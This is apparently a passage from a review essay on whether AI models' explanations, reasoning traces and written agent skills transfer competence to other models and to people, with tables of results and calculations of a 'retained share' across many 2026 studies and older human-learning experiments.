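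In a second test, users asked the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, for a moral verdict and included their own opinion, and the model agreed with them. The researchers then asked it why. After training, it cited the user's opinion in 84 per cent of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict, and in 82 per cent of those where it had made no difference. Before training, both figures were 1 per cent. This suggests that the model had learned to name a likely cause, but not to identify when that cause had affected its verdict. The larger model did better, citing the opinion in 61 per cent of the cases where it had changed the verdict and 31 per cent of those where it had not.

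Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on a narrower question, answering only yes or no to whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both became about as accurate as Opus 4.8. But Llama, trained on the same examples about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the roles reversed. This conflicts with Li, Guo and colleagues' earlier finding that Qwen was better than Llama at predicting how hints affected Qwen's answers. Karvonen and colleagues can't explain the conflict. The advantage may be fragile, or it may need more training data to appear on a broader task.

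They also gave predictors three tools that turn a model's activations into descriptions, but none of the tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation did. One reason is that the descriptions rarely connected a cause with its effect. One tool mentioned the relevant concepts often enough, but it explicitly linked the edited feature to the behaviour for only 3 of the 479 edits that mattered.

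### Why the results disagree

The table puts the results for models' own explanations side by side.

| Work | What the model explained | Who predicted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Judgements about short records | Five models | 3.8 to 10.8 points |
| Hong and Roth, general knowledge | Yes-or-no answers | People | 2 points |
| Hong and Roth, general knowledge | Yes-or-no answers | Two models | About 15 and 30 points |
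| Hong and Roth, passages | Answers found in a text | GPT-5-mini | 2.8 to 4.5 points (explanation after the answer) |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Unexpected behaviour | Five models | None before training |

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers report their results. Normalization exaggerates the gap between a gain of 36.5 per cent and the 2 points gained by human readers. In raw accuracy, the most that any model's explanations added was 10.8 points.

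The predictor's own ability also matters. A strong predictor makes fewer errors without help, so an explanation can correct fewer errors and spoil more correct predictions. Normalization corrects for the smaller room for improvement, but not for the difficulty of the remaining cases. Predictor ability can't fully account for the results, though, because the untrained explanations in the test of unexpected behaviour didn't help the weak predictors either.

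The difference most likely comes from the kind of behaviour being explained. A medical record lists perhaps ten features, and the model's answer presumably depends on a few of them. An explanation that names those few gives the predictor most of what it needs, since the altered question changes one or two features from the same list. Gemma's error was caused by what the parameters were called, which hardly anyone would offer as a reason. A model asked to justify a range of numbers will cite arithmetic instead. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that the difference in tasks may explain why their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues.

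This would be fairly easy to check by having the same models explain both kinds of behaviour to the same predictors. If the explanations helped with the records and not with the odd behaviour, the choice of predictors could not be the cause of the difference. Until someone does this, a high simulatability score on structured records is weak evidence that a model can explain its surprising mistakes.

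### Reasoning traces given to weaker models

Many models now write a long chain of reasoning, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. A trace can help another model solve the same problem, so researchers can score the trace by that model's correct answers rather than by predictions. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) does this with a measure called *transfer utility*.

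They cut a trace off after some percentage of its sentences and give the beginning to a much weaker model, which continues the reasoning and answers. They repeat this at many points along the trace and sort the results into 50 intervals, each covering 2 per cent of its length. *First-order transfer utility* is the weak model's average accuracy over all the intervals:

F = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₅₀) / 50

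Here aₖ is the accuracy in the kth interval. If the weak model is right 20 per cent of the time throughout the first half of the trace and 80 per cent throughout the second half, F is 0.50.

*Second-order transfer utility* measures how evenly the useful information is spread. The researchers note the interval in which the weak model first answers each problem correctly. If hₖ is the proportion of first successes in the kth interval, the score is

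H = −(h₁ log h₁ + … + h₅₀ log h₅₀) / log 50

An interval with no first successes adds nothing to the sum. H is 0 if every first success falls in the same interval, which might happen if the traces always revealed the answer in the opening sentence. H is 1 if first successes are spread equally over all 50 intervals.

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 traces, one from each of 12 open models on each of 7,033 problems in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic. They calculated transfer utility only from traces that reached the correct answer. The main weak models were Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (1 billion).

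More accurate models tended to write less useful traces. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its first-order score was −0.39, and −0.37 after adjusting for trace length. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81 per cent, but ranked eleventh of 12 for transfer. OpenReasoning-32B was only 58 per cent accurate but ranked second. A strong model may skip steps that only a weaker model needs.

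The tendency is less firm than those figures suggest. Kimi-K2-Thinking tied for third in accuracy and came first in transfer, while Magistral-Small was in the lower half for accuracy and came last in transfer. The correlation between the two overall rankings of the 12 models is only about −0.17. The published interval for the −0.39, from −0.42 to −0.36, is also much too narrow to reflect the uncertainty from testing only 12 models, since another 12 could well give a different result.

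A trace can also help simply by containing the answer. Roytburg and colleagues made two checks for this:

- They located the first appearance of the correct answer in each trace and recalculated the scores using only the text before it. The new ranking of models agreed well with the old one, with an average correlation of 0.84.
- They adjusted the scores for how well the weak models did with the first half of each trace, where an early answer would have the most effect. The correlation with the original ranking was 0.76.

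Both checks make it unlikely that one model ranks above another only because it gives away more answers. But they don't show how much of each score comes from usable reasoning, because removing the answers could make every model's traces much less useful without changing the ranking.

The measure also does not account for the weak model's score without a trace. The paper reports that the weak models solved about 21 per cent of the mathematics problems unaided, which allows a rough estimate of how much the traces helped. Kimi's first-order score on those problems was 0.60, and the source's score is 1 because only correct traces count. The weak models therefore gained (0.60 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.49 of the possible improvement from Kimi's traces. For GPT-OSS-120B, with a score of 0.35, the figure is 0.18. Both estimates are probably too high, because the problems that the strong models solved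 must be easier than the rest, so the weak models would solve more than 21 per cent of them unaided.

### Borrowed reasoning that corrects or misleads

Testing only correct traces hides the harm a bad one can do. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, passed traces between five models, including traces that led to wrong answers. After a separate model removed any explicit statement of the answer from one model's trace, they put the trace where another model would normally write its own and let that model answer. The main test had 100 questions that asked for a clinical value, such as a risk score, based on patient notes.

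The table shows how many of the 100 questions each model answered correctly. Nemotron, the smallest, has 1.5 billion parameters, and QwQ has 32 billion.

| Model answering | No reasoning | Its own trace | Nemotron's trace | QwQ's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | 10 | 14 | 14 (its own) | 34 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 18 | 24 | 15 | 37 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45 | 43 | 24 | 39 |
| QwQ-32B | 36 | 38 | 30 | 38 (its own) |
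| DAPO-32B | 38 | 41 | 34 | 37 |

These totals limit how many answers the borrowed traces could have corrected or spoiled. With QwQ's traces, Nemotron went from 10 right answers to 34, so the traces corrected at least 24 of its answers and spoiled at most 10. With Nemotron's traces, GPT-OSS fell from 45 right answers to 24, so the traces misled it on at least 21 questions that it could answer without reasoning. GPT-OSS evidently relied on the borrowed reasoning even when it led to a worse answer than the model gave on its own.

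The same figures include a real case of a source that scores below the untaught baseline, where the retained share is misleading. With QwQ as the source and Nemotron as the recipient, the share is (34 − 10) / (38 − 10) = 0.86. With GPT-OSS as the recipient, it is (39 − 45) / (38 − 45), which is also 0.86, although GPT-OSS did slightly worse with QwQ's traces than with no reasoning. (A loss of 6 answers in 100 could be chance.)

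Pal and colleagues were mainly interested in whether different models give the same answer after reading the same trace. The models agreed 25 per cent of the time without a shared trace and up to 66 per cent with one, counting cases where they agreed on a wrong answer. Agreement can rise without accuracy improving. When Pal and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model further training on the medical questions, agreement among the models that read its traces rose from 11 to 39 per cent, while their average accuracy went from 30 to 29 per cent.

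Readers' opinions are also a poor guide. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rated GPT-OSS's reasoning much less clear than DAPO's, but the five models averaged 39 per cent with GPT-OSS's traces and 38 per cent with DAPO's.

### From these scores to a retained share

A simulatability score puts limits on how well someone could do the task, but the limits are narrow only if the source is nearly always right. Take a test with two possible answers to each item. Suppose that a predictor gives the source's answer on a proportion S of the items, and that someone then submits these predictions as answers to the task. If the source is right on a proportion T of the items, the accuracy E of the predictions satisfies

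S + T − 1 ≤ E ≤ 1 − |S − T|

E is lowest when the predictor differs from the source only on items that the source got right, and highest when as many of the differences as possible are on items that the source got wrong. The table shows these extremes for a predictor that matches the source on 80 per cent of items, with an untaught baseline of 50 per cent.

| Source's accuracy | Accuracy of the predictions as answers | Retained share |
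|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% to 85% | 0.56 to 0.78 |
| 70% | 50% to 90% | 0 to 2 |

With the weaker source, an explanation that is useless for the task can have the same simulatability as one that lets the recipient far outperform the source. An experimenter who wants to measure both simulatability and usefulness for the task should therefore score each prediction twice, once against the source's answer and once against the correct one.

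Explanations of single answers are also narrower than rules. Mayne and colleagues changed at most two features at a time, so a high score shows that an explanation holds for very similar cases. A model could give a good local explanation of every answer and still be unable to state a rule that covers them all. An experimenter could measure how much competence such explanations convey together by giving an untaught recipient the source's explanations of, say, 20 answers and testing it on new items. A second recipient should get the same 20 questions and answers without the explanations, because a recipient can learn from the examples alone.

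In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth came close to this design. They trained a small model on a larger model's answers, with or without explanations. Of the explanations, only step-by-step reasoning consistently made the small model better at answering new questions as the larger one would. But they compared its answers with the larger model's, not with the correct ones, so the result shows only how well it imitates the larger model.

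Reasoning traces are limited in a different way because the recipient answers the same question that the source worked through. It can succeed by finishing the source's calculation without learning how to do another. An experimenter could fix this by giving the recipient a trace that calculates a clinical score for one patient, then asking it to calculate that type of score for a patient whose notes the source has never seen.

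## Written procedures passed between AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An *agent skill* is a short written procedure that an agent loads into its context to help with a kind of task. When a skill draws on one agent's experience and another agent works from it, the arrangement is much like the one Mathews and colleagues set up between learners and yoked subjects, but on a far larger scale. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public and company collections, including some duplicates. A skill's main file is typically 4.8 kilobytes, or roughly 800 words.

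In the most common format, a skill is a folder whose main file contains a name, a one-line description and the instructions. The folder may also hold programs or reference material. The agent first sees only the name and description, and opens the rest if the skill seems relevant. A skill can therefore fail because the agent never reads the instructions, which could not happen with the learners' transcripts.

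*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a procedure, a condition for stopping, and an interface for agents to call it. This definition distinguishes skills from tools, which perform one fixed operation, from plans, which serve a single task, and from stored memories, which record what happened rather than what to do.

Most of the evidence here comes from *SkillsBench* and three other experiments from 2026: *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* by Huang, Xu and colleagues, *Learning by Doing* by Chalef, Evans and colleagues, and *SkillEvolBench* by Lei, Wan and colleagues. They differ in whose competence the text is meant to transfer.

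| Experiment | Whose experience goes into the text | Who writes it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, curated skills | People who know the field | People | 18 agents |
| SkillsBench, self-written skills | Nobody's experience of the task | The agent, before solving the task | A fresh session of the same agent |
| Huang and colleagues | The user's own earlier attempts | One of five models | The agent that made the attempts |
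| Chalef and colleagues | A stronger agent's verified solutions | A separate compiler | Three cheaper agents |
| SkillEvolBench, self-written skills | The user's own earlier attempts | A separate model call | The same agent on later tasks |

### Skills written without doing the task

SkillsBench has 87 tasks from professional work, and a program checks each result. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of a model and the software that operates it, three times per task, with and without curated skills. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. In one task, the agent had to find which river stations were at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents improvised a statistical method and passed 1.9 per cent of the time. The skill specified the probability distribution that is standard for US river data, and the pass rate rose to 68.5 per cent.

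Li and colleagues also tested three of the agents with skills the agents had written for themselves. Each agent wrote the skill in one session, then attempted the task with it in a fresh session.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% (−8.1) | 61.2% (+18.2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% (−11.3) | 66.5% (+19.7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% (−11.5) | 60.8% (+24.8) |

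An earlier version, from February 2026, tested older models on fewer of the current tasks and reported a much smaller average loss of 1.3 points for self-written skills. Its abstract concluded that models cannot reliably write the procedural knowledge they benefit from reading.

That conclusion goes further than the design allows. The current instructions include "Do not solve the task directly", and in the earlier version the agent also had to write the procedure before trying the task, so the writers had no newly learned competence to pass on. The skills they wrote are closer to the control rules that an untrained copy of the source writes. The result is evidence that a model's general knowledge is a poor substitute for an expert's, but it is little evidence about whether a model can explain a task it has learned.

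It isn't clear that the text caused most of the loss. Li and colleagues examined 12 GPT-5.5 and Gemini runs with extreme differences between conditions, and in 10 of them the model never opened or mentioned the skills. The low scores in such runs must have another cause. Missing runs, which count against the score, may explain a little of the loss, but at most about 1 point for GPT-5.5 and 3 for Gemini. With Claude, the writing and solving sessions shared a working environment, and in one task the writing used up the run before the solver had produced anything.

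Some skills misled their readers. One described the coordinates in a 3D scan as millimetres, and both solvers that used it submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. Li and colleagues later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading too. The clearest success was also poor evidence of explanation, because the writer had access to the task's environment and the skill listed that particular web page's faulty components and the elements the checker would inspect. This is leakage, and the list would be of little use on another page.

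We can't calculate a strict retained share for the curated skills, because nobody measured how well the people who wrote them could do the tasks. If we assume these people could do every task, the shares for the three agents are 0.32, 0.37 and 0.39. Real experts would probably fail some tasks, which would make the shares higher.

### Writers who work from someone else's records

Huang and colleagues had the writer work from the real experience of the agent that would use the skill. Six models, the *targets*, attempted half of the tasks in each of five domains: household tasks in a text game, spreadsheets, programming, web search and the use of software tools. A writer model then read the records of one target's attempts, noted what had worked or failed in each, and merged its notes into a single skill. The target attempted the other half with and without that skill. Five of the six models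 also served as writers, but the smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, couldn't reliably follow the writing procedure.

Two averages summarize the results in each domain. *Extraction efficacy* describes a writer, and *target evolvability* describes a user:

extraction efficacy = average change in score over the six targets, for one writer

target evolvability = average change in score over the five writers, for one target

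The skills raised the score in 75 per cent of the 150 combinations of writer, target and domain, and lowered it in 25 per cent. Scores fell in 13 per cent of the combinations for spreadsheets, 13 per cent for programming and 47 per cent for household tasks. Many of the changes were only a point or two, so some of the gains and losses are probably due to chance.

The best performers were often poor writers. The figures for spreadsheets show the pattern most clearly.

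| Model | Own score without a skill | Extraction efficacy as a writer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.2% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.3% | +3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | +5.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 23.8% | +3.3 |

In both web search and tool use, the best performer among the five writers was also the worst writer, though in tool use it came last by only 0.03 points. But in household tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at both performing and writing.

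Huang and colleagues' explanation is that writing a skill is a separate ability from doing the task. The writer has to work out from another agent's records what went wrong, then turn that into advice the agent can carry out. A model that can solve a spreadsheet problem may not be able to do either. In one pair of spreadsheet skills, the better one warned that the software reading the file might not evaluate formulas, and told the agent to calculate the values first. The worse one gave vague advice that is hard to act on, such as "resolve the contract before coding".

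Most of the skills GPT-5.4 wrote described other models' attempts, so its low score as a writer is not evidence that it explains its own competence badly. The 25 cases in which a model wrote from its own records are closer to self-explanation. Those skills raised the model's score by 2.4 points on average, compared with 2.6 for skills that the other four writers produced from the same models' records. Having done the work apparently gave a writer no advantage, perhaps because it saw the same written record whether or not the work was its own.

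### A stronger agent's solutions

The design closest to the grammar experiments comes from Zep, a company that sells a system for turning agents' work into skills. Chalef and colleagues had a teacher, Claude Opus 5.5, attempt every task in three collections: customer support for a bank, code that operates everyday apps, and office operations under written policies. Zep's compiler, which uses language models, wrote skills from the attempts that had passed an external check. Three cheaper models then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills, which they could choose from a list and read in full.

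Chalef and colleagues report the three scores needed to calculate the retained share. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 at medium reasoning effort passed 21.1 per cent of the bank tasks alone and 36.6 per cent with skills, while the teacher passed 57.2 per cent, so the retained share is (36.6 − 21.1)/(57.2 − 21.1) = 0.43. The table gives each model's shares, calculated this way, from the lowest to the highest effort at which it ran.

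| Recipient | Bank support (teacher 57.2%) | Everyday apps (teacher 97.3%) | Office operations (teacher 52.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.19, 0.22, 0.28 | 0.65, 0.74, 0.88 | 0.41, 0.47, 0.47 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.26, 0.43, 0.61 | 0.73, 0.96, 1.15 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.58, 0.59 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.91 | 1.9, 2.0, 2.9 |

The skills raised the pass rate in all 26 cases, by 4.5 to 18.8 points, but the shares vary from 0.19 to 2.9, largely because the teacher's lead varies. DeepSeek gained 8.8 and 6.4 points on bank support and about 8.5 on office operations. Its shares on office operations are much larger because the teacher led it there by only 2.9 to 4.5 points. That lead is also uncertain, since the teacher's score comes from one attempt at each of 625 tasks and has a standard error of about 2 points. The shares for everyday apps are unreliable too, because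 most recipients passed about nine-tenths of the tasks unaided. The most informative shares, those for bank support and for the first two models on office operations, lie between 0.19 and 0.67.

The gain and the share can move in opposite directions. As GPT-6 Luna's reasoning effort rose from low to maximum on the bank tasks, its gain fell from 8.5 to 5.2 points, but its share rose from 0.19 to 0.28. With more reasoning, it solved more tasks without the skills, so the skills had a smaller gap to the teacher to close.

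These shares were measured differently from the 0.72 in the grammar experiment in three ways. The teacher did not write the text. It was also a stronger model than the recipients, so its lead over them partly reflects general ability. And the recipients attempted the same tasks that the skills came from, whereas the learners and their partners in the grammar experiment sorted new strings. The first two differences probably make the shares understate how much the text conveys, while the third may raise them a great deal.

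### Tasks the teacher failed, and tasks it never saw

Most of the gain came from tasks the teacher had solved. Across the eight bank support runs, recipients gained an average of 17.0 points on tasks the teacher passed in all four attempts and 5.0 on tasks it passed one to three times. On the 30 tasks it never passed, they gained 0.6, which could easily be chance. A retained share is meaningless for those 30 tasks, because the teacher's score is 0 and can't exceed the baseline.

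On office operations, recipients gained 11.0 to 18.2 points on tasks the teacher had passed and 2.0 to 5.6 on those it had failed. The smaller gain might come from skills for similar tasks. Without a control text of similar length, the longer prompt or the extra tool for reading skills could also explain it. Neither can easily explain the difference between the two sets of tasks, so the content of the skills probably accounts for most of the larger gain.

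The collection of everyday apps allows a stricter comparison because each scenario has three versions with different details. On the 96 tasks where a skill cited that task's own solution, recipients gained 5.9 to 22.2 points. On the 48 other versions of the same scenarios, the change was between −1.4 and +2.1 points in eight of the nine runs, and +9.0 in the other. If the skills had captured the general procedure for a scenario, recipients should have gained more on these versions. They may have had little room to improve on some of them, but the result still suggests that repeating the same task contributed a lot to the large shares for this collection.

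The skills also did harm. In each run on office operations, they turned 73 to 94 tasks from mostly failed to mostly passed, and 14 to 32 from mostly passed to mostly failed. In 3 to 9 of the lost tasks, the agent had read the skill for that task, which the teacher had passed. One task on the everyday apps was lost because the compiler merged two versions of a scenario into one skill and kept only one of their conflicting rules. One rule was about songs that were "liked and downloaded", and the other was about songs that were "liked or downloaded".

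One part of the work did test skills on new tasks. A small model, Qwen3-8B, played household games, and the compiler wrote 22 skills from its attempts. The same model then played different games in unseen rooms. With the skills, its success rate rose from 42.8 to 75.4 per cent when its prompt always contained the same worked example, and from 74.6 to 82.8 per cent when the example matched the type of task. The skills evidently contained some general knowledge, such as the steps for heating an object, but a matching example already supplied much of it.

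The retained share is undefined for these games because the source and the recipient are the same model with the same weights, so T equals B. Only the stock of written records improved between the first games and the later ones, and the compiler may have added its own knowledge when it turned those records into skills.

### Whose records to use

Huang and colleagues' spreadsheet results suggest that a stronger agent's experience is better material for writing a skill. They gave all six targets two skills, both written by GPT-5.4-mini but based on different agents' attempts. The skill based on GPT-5.4's attempts raised every target's score, by 1.8 to 9.5 points. The one based on Qwen3.5-9B's attempts helped less and lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points.

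*SkillMentor* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. It trained a skill-writing model on the failures of each of eight agents and tested the resulting skills on all eight. Stronger agents did almost as well with skills learned from weaker agents as with skills learned from their own failures, and occasionally better. Weaker agents benefited less from skills learned from stronger agents than from their own. The proposed reason is that strong agents make fewer mistakes, so skills based on them leave out steps that weaker agents need.

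The two findings are compatible if a skill needs both a working procedure and a warning about each place where the user is likely to go wrong. A strong agent's records supply the procedure and a weak agent's records supply the warnings. *D-Skill* (2026) provides direct evidence for this. A strong model, the analyst, wrote skills for a weaker student from three kinds of record, and the results give the share of the teacher's lead over the student that each kind closed:

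| What the analyst read | Share of the teacher's lead closed |
|---|---|
| The student's attempts only | 0.38 to 0.45 |
| The teacher's attempts only | 0.55 to 0.71 |
| Both, compared task by task | 0.85 to 0.89 |

This is the same measure as the retained share. With the same source, recipient and analyst, the share ranged from about 0.6 to nearly 0.9, depending on whether the analyst could see the recipient's mistakes. A teacher writing alone for an unknown reader cannot see those mistakes. *Skill Transfer* (2026) uses the same idea to repair a skill that already works for a strong agent. The method finds where a weak agent's runs with the skill depart from the strong agent's, and edits the text at those points.

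However, a better writer can't make up for a weak model following the procedure. *Work2Skill* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B each write skills from recordings of people using a computer, then tested both sets on both models. Both models scored higher with either set than with no skills, and higher with GPT-5.5's skills than with Qwen3.5-9B's. The advantage of GPT-5.5's skills was larger when GPT-5.5 used them (9.4 percentage points), and Qwen3.5-9B remained far behind GPT-5.5 with either set. Part of that gap is probably competence lost in following the procedure, which changing the writer affects only indirectly.

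A model can write skills that help another model but hurt its own performance. In *WikiSkill* (2026), skills drawn from Qwen-3.5-4B's experience lowered its own score on office documents from 30.2 to 28.5 per cent, but raised the larger Qwen-3.6-27B's score from 42.1 to 52.9 per cent. Testing only the small model would have made the skills look useless.

Some comparisons use a figure that resembles the retained share but leaves out the untaught baseline. *SkillAdam* (2026) moved skills from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4-mini and reports an average "retention ratio" of 81.3 per cent, which is the smaller model's score divided by the larger one's. Suppose the larger model scores 80 per cent with a skill, and the smaller one scores 64 with it and 60 without. The retention ratio is 64/80, or 80 per cent, although the skill added only 4 points. The retained share is (64 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.20.

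### Revising skills after use

Revising a procedure after further attempts should help if the first draft leaves out what its user needs. Lei and colleagues tested this with 30 groups of six related tasks. An agent attempted three learning tasks from each group and received feedback from a checker. After some or all of these attempts, a separate model call could write a skill or revise the existing one. Lei and colleagues then froze the skills and gave the agent three harder tasks. One hid the need for the skill in a broader request, one included a tempting shortcut, and one required several skills at once.

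The table shows average success on the harder tasks for ten models. The skills written by people were deliberately incomplete so that revision could add to them. I calculated average success with skills from the reported average changes.

| What the agent had | Success on the harder tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% |
| A skill written before any attempt | 32.1% |
| A skill written from experience, revised after failures | 32.1% |
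| A skill written from experience, revised after every attempt | 35.1% |
| A person's skill, never revised | 32.2% |
| A person's skill, revised after failures | 34.0% |
| A person's skill, revised after every attempt | 35.5% |
| Shortened records of the earlier attempts | 37.6% |

Skills that were revised frequently worked better than those revised occasionally or never, but they still barely improved on having no skills. Each model was tested on 90 harder tasks, so the 0.4-point gain from self-written skills amounts to less than half a task per model.

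Agents did best with the records of earlier attempts. The self-written skills were based on material in these records, which the same agents could use, so the skills must have left out something helpful. This transfer gap therefore looks more like a loss in the text than a failure to follow it. But the records gave only a small advantage over having nothing, about 2.6 tasks per model.

Success on the old tasks was a poor guide to success on the new ones. When Claude Opus 4.6 repeated the learning tasks, it passed 48.9 per cent with skills revised after failures and 38.9 per cent without skills. On the new, harder tasks, it passed 32.2 per cent with the skills and 37.8 per cent without them. Zep's main results all come from repeated tasks, so they may also overstate how much the skills would help with new work.

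Making the skills bigger didn't solve the problem either. When Lei and colleagues required every revision to add or update a supporting file, such as a script or a table, the libraries grew but success on the harder tasks mostly stayed flat or fell. Gemini 3 Flash had one of the largest libraries, and its success rate fell from 35.6 to 27.8 per cent. Some of the added files probably described details of the earlier tasks that no longer applied.

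### What useful skills had in common

Long skills helped less in SkillsBench. With tasks grouped from shortest to longest skills, the gains were 19.0, 21.5, 14.5 and 0.7 points. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, and those with four or more gained 10.1. These comparisons are between different tasks, and only five tasks had the longest skills, so they don't show that shortening a skill would improve it.

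When Huang and colleagues changed the text directly, rewriting the same skill as a numbered list, bullet points, a checklist or prose made no significant difference to any of the six targets, but changing the writer affected five of them. Content therefore matters more than layout, but good content is hard to recognize. When GPT-5.4 compared two skills and guessed which would work better, it was right 46.4 per cent of the time, and only 15.8 per cent when the true difference was at least 5 points. It tended to choose text that read well, which was often less useful.

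By comparing good skills with bad ones, Huang and colleagues identified three properties that tended to go with larger gains:

- The skill explains how a particular failure comes about.
- Its advice is specific enough to act on.
- It names risky actions to avoid.

With these criteria, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose to 73.8 per cent. That figure is probably too high, because the criteria came from the same collection of skills that the model judged. In a fairer test, writers received the criteria before producing new skills. This improved the results in all nine combinations tested, by 1.55 points on average. A list of conventional virtues, such as clarity, completeness and good structure, lowered the results by 0.59 points.

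The records used to write the skills also mattered. Skills based only on failed attempts were consistently the worst, since a list of mistakes doesn't show the agent what to do instead. The best mixture of successes and failures depended on the domain. For household tasks, the best mixture was mostly failures, which showed the agent what actions the game would reject.

Li and colleagues' most successful skills were similarly concrete. They included working programs with sensible default settings, named the right data source, or gave the exact file format the checker required. Skills lowered scores on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. The harmful skills often prescribed one elaborate method without saying when a simpler one would do.

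Specific advice can also be too closely tied to one task. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) compared skills for whole tasks with skills for the steps within them, across eleven models. When agents moved to other tasks, skills for steps could help even where skills for whole tasks did harm, and skills written in words transferred better than those written in code. Many tasks include a step such as checking a file's column names before merging it with another, so a writer can describe that step precisely without tying the advice to one task.

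## People taught by a model's rules

An AI agent can keep a written procedure in its context and reread it at every step, but a person reads slowly, can hold only a few items in mind at once, and often has to do the task later without the text. People also differ from one another far more than copies of a model do, so we can learn little about a text from one or two readers.

### Michie's criterion

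In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed judging learning systems partly by what they can teach people. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) restates his three levels:

- A *weak* learner gets better at prediction as it sees more data.
- A *strong* learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as logical rules.
- An *ultra-strong* learner also teaches its hypothesis to people, who then do better than they would by studying the data alone.

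The last criterion sets a higher baseline than the grammar experiments did, where the controls had no information to work from. Suppose untaught people score 50 per cent, people who read the system's rules score 70, and people who spend the same time studying its training examples score 75. The rules help, but the system isn't ultra-strong. To be ultra-strong, its rules would have to be worth more to a person, measured in example equivalents, than all the examples they could study instead.

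### Students and an invented chemistry

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues applied the criterion in an experiment. Their learning system, Metagol, searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. The task used a made-up chemistry in which two kinds of link, q1 and q2, connected substances with names like "ab" and "ac". Some pairs of substances reacted exothermically.

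Metagol found four rules, which together mean that X reacts with Y if a link of either kind leads from X to some substance Z and a link of either kind leads from Z to Y. The rules have the same structure as a definition of "grandparent", with the two kinds of link in place of "father" and "mother".

The participants were 43 cognitive science students who knew some logic programming. One group of 22 first tried to work out the rules from the examples and answered seven questions. They then read Metagol's rules and answered seven similar questions. The other 21 did an unrelated task instead, then read the rules. Only one student worked out the correct rules unaided, and the scores exclude that student.

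| Students | Correct answers out of 7 |
|---|---|
| After studying the examples | 1.76 |
| The same students, after reading the rules | 5.24 |
| Students who went straight to the rules | 4.33 |

The correct rules would give a score of 7. With 1.76 as the baseline, the retained share is (5.24 − 1.76)/(7 − 1.76) = 0.66 for the first group and 0.49 for the second. The second figure is safer, because the first group had already practised on similar questions. The baseline looks too low, presumably because students who had no idea often declined to guess. Five of the seven questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would give an average of at least 2.5. With 2.5 as the baseline, the shares fall to 0.61 and 0.41.

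Metagol's written rules are also the rules it uses, so the whole transfer gap here comes from readers' mistakes in following them.

An earlier experiment in the same work, with 78 students, found that they understood rules about family relations better when the rules used "mother" and "father" instead of "q1" and "q2". Students who could say what relation the rules defined also answered more questions correctly. To reduce readers' mistakes, a source writing for people should probably give its concepts familiar names where it can.

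### Testing after the text is gone

Muggleton and colleagues define the comprehensibility of rules as people's accuracy on new cases after they briefly study the rules and can no longer see them. But in the family experiment, the rules reappeared on the screen with the questions, and the chemistry experiment seems to have used the same format. If so, the scores in both experiments measure how well the rules helped students who could still read them, not what the students remembered.

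The retained share can vary greatly with when readers are tested and whether they still have the text. Suppose a source scores 90 per cent and untaught people score 50. Readers score 80 with the text in front of them, 68 just after the experimenter takes it away, and 60 a week later. The retained shares are then 0.75, 0.45 and 0.25. The first figure matters for a checklist that people will keep beside them, and the last for a training course.

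Each test needs its own group of readers, because answering questions gives people practice. An untaught group should take the delayed test too, in case people pick up something about the task during the week. A person can't start each question afresh as a model can, so the question order should vary between people.

The number of people needed also depends on how much their scores vary. In the chemistry experiment the standard deviation was about 2.2 correct answers. With 21 people per group, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 0.7, so a true difference of one answer could easily go unnoticed. About 39 people per group would reduce the standard error to 0.5. Testing everyone before teaching also helps, because the experimenter can then allow for each person's starting level.

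### Explanations that make people worse

A person may do worse after reading a correct explanation than after reading none. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people to win the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. The nine squares become territories on three islands, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. They disguised the game because three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect, partly since most adults already played it well.

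Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine others, and then chose moves in rotated or flipped versions of the first 15. During training, everyone saw which moves were right. Half also saw explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers had adapted from the rules of a learning system called MIPlain. Nobody had the explanations during the final test, so it measured what people had learned, at least in the short term.

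The rules rely on *pairs*. A player has a pair when they hold two of the three places in a winning line and the third is empty. To win in two moves, the player makes a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player wins by completing the other. To win in three, the player first makes a single pair that the opponent must block, choosing one that allows the two-move win after the block.

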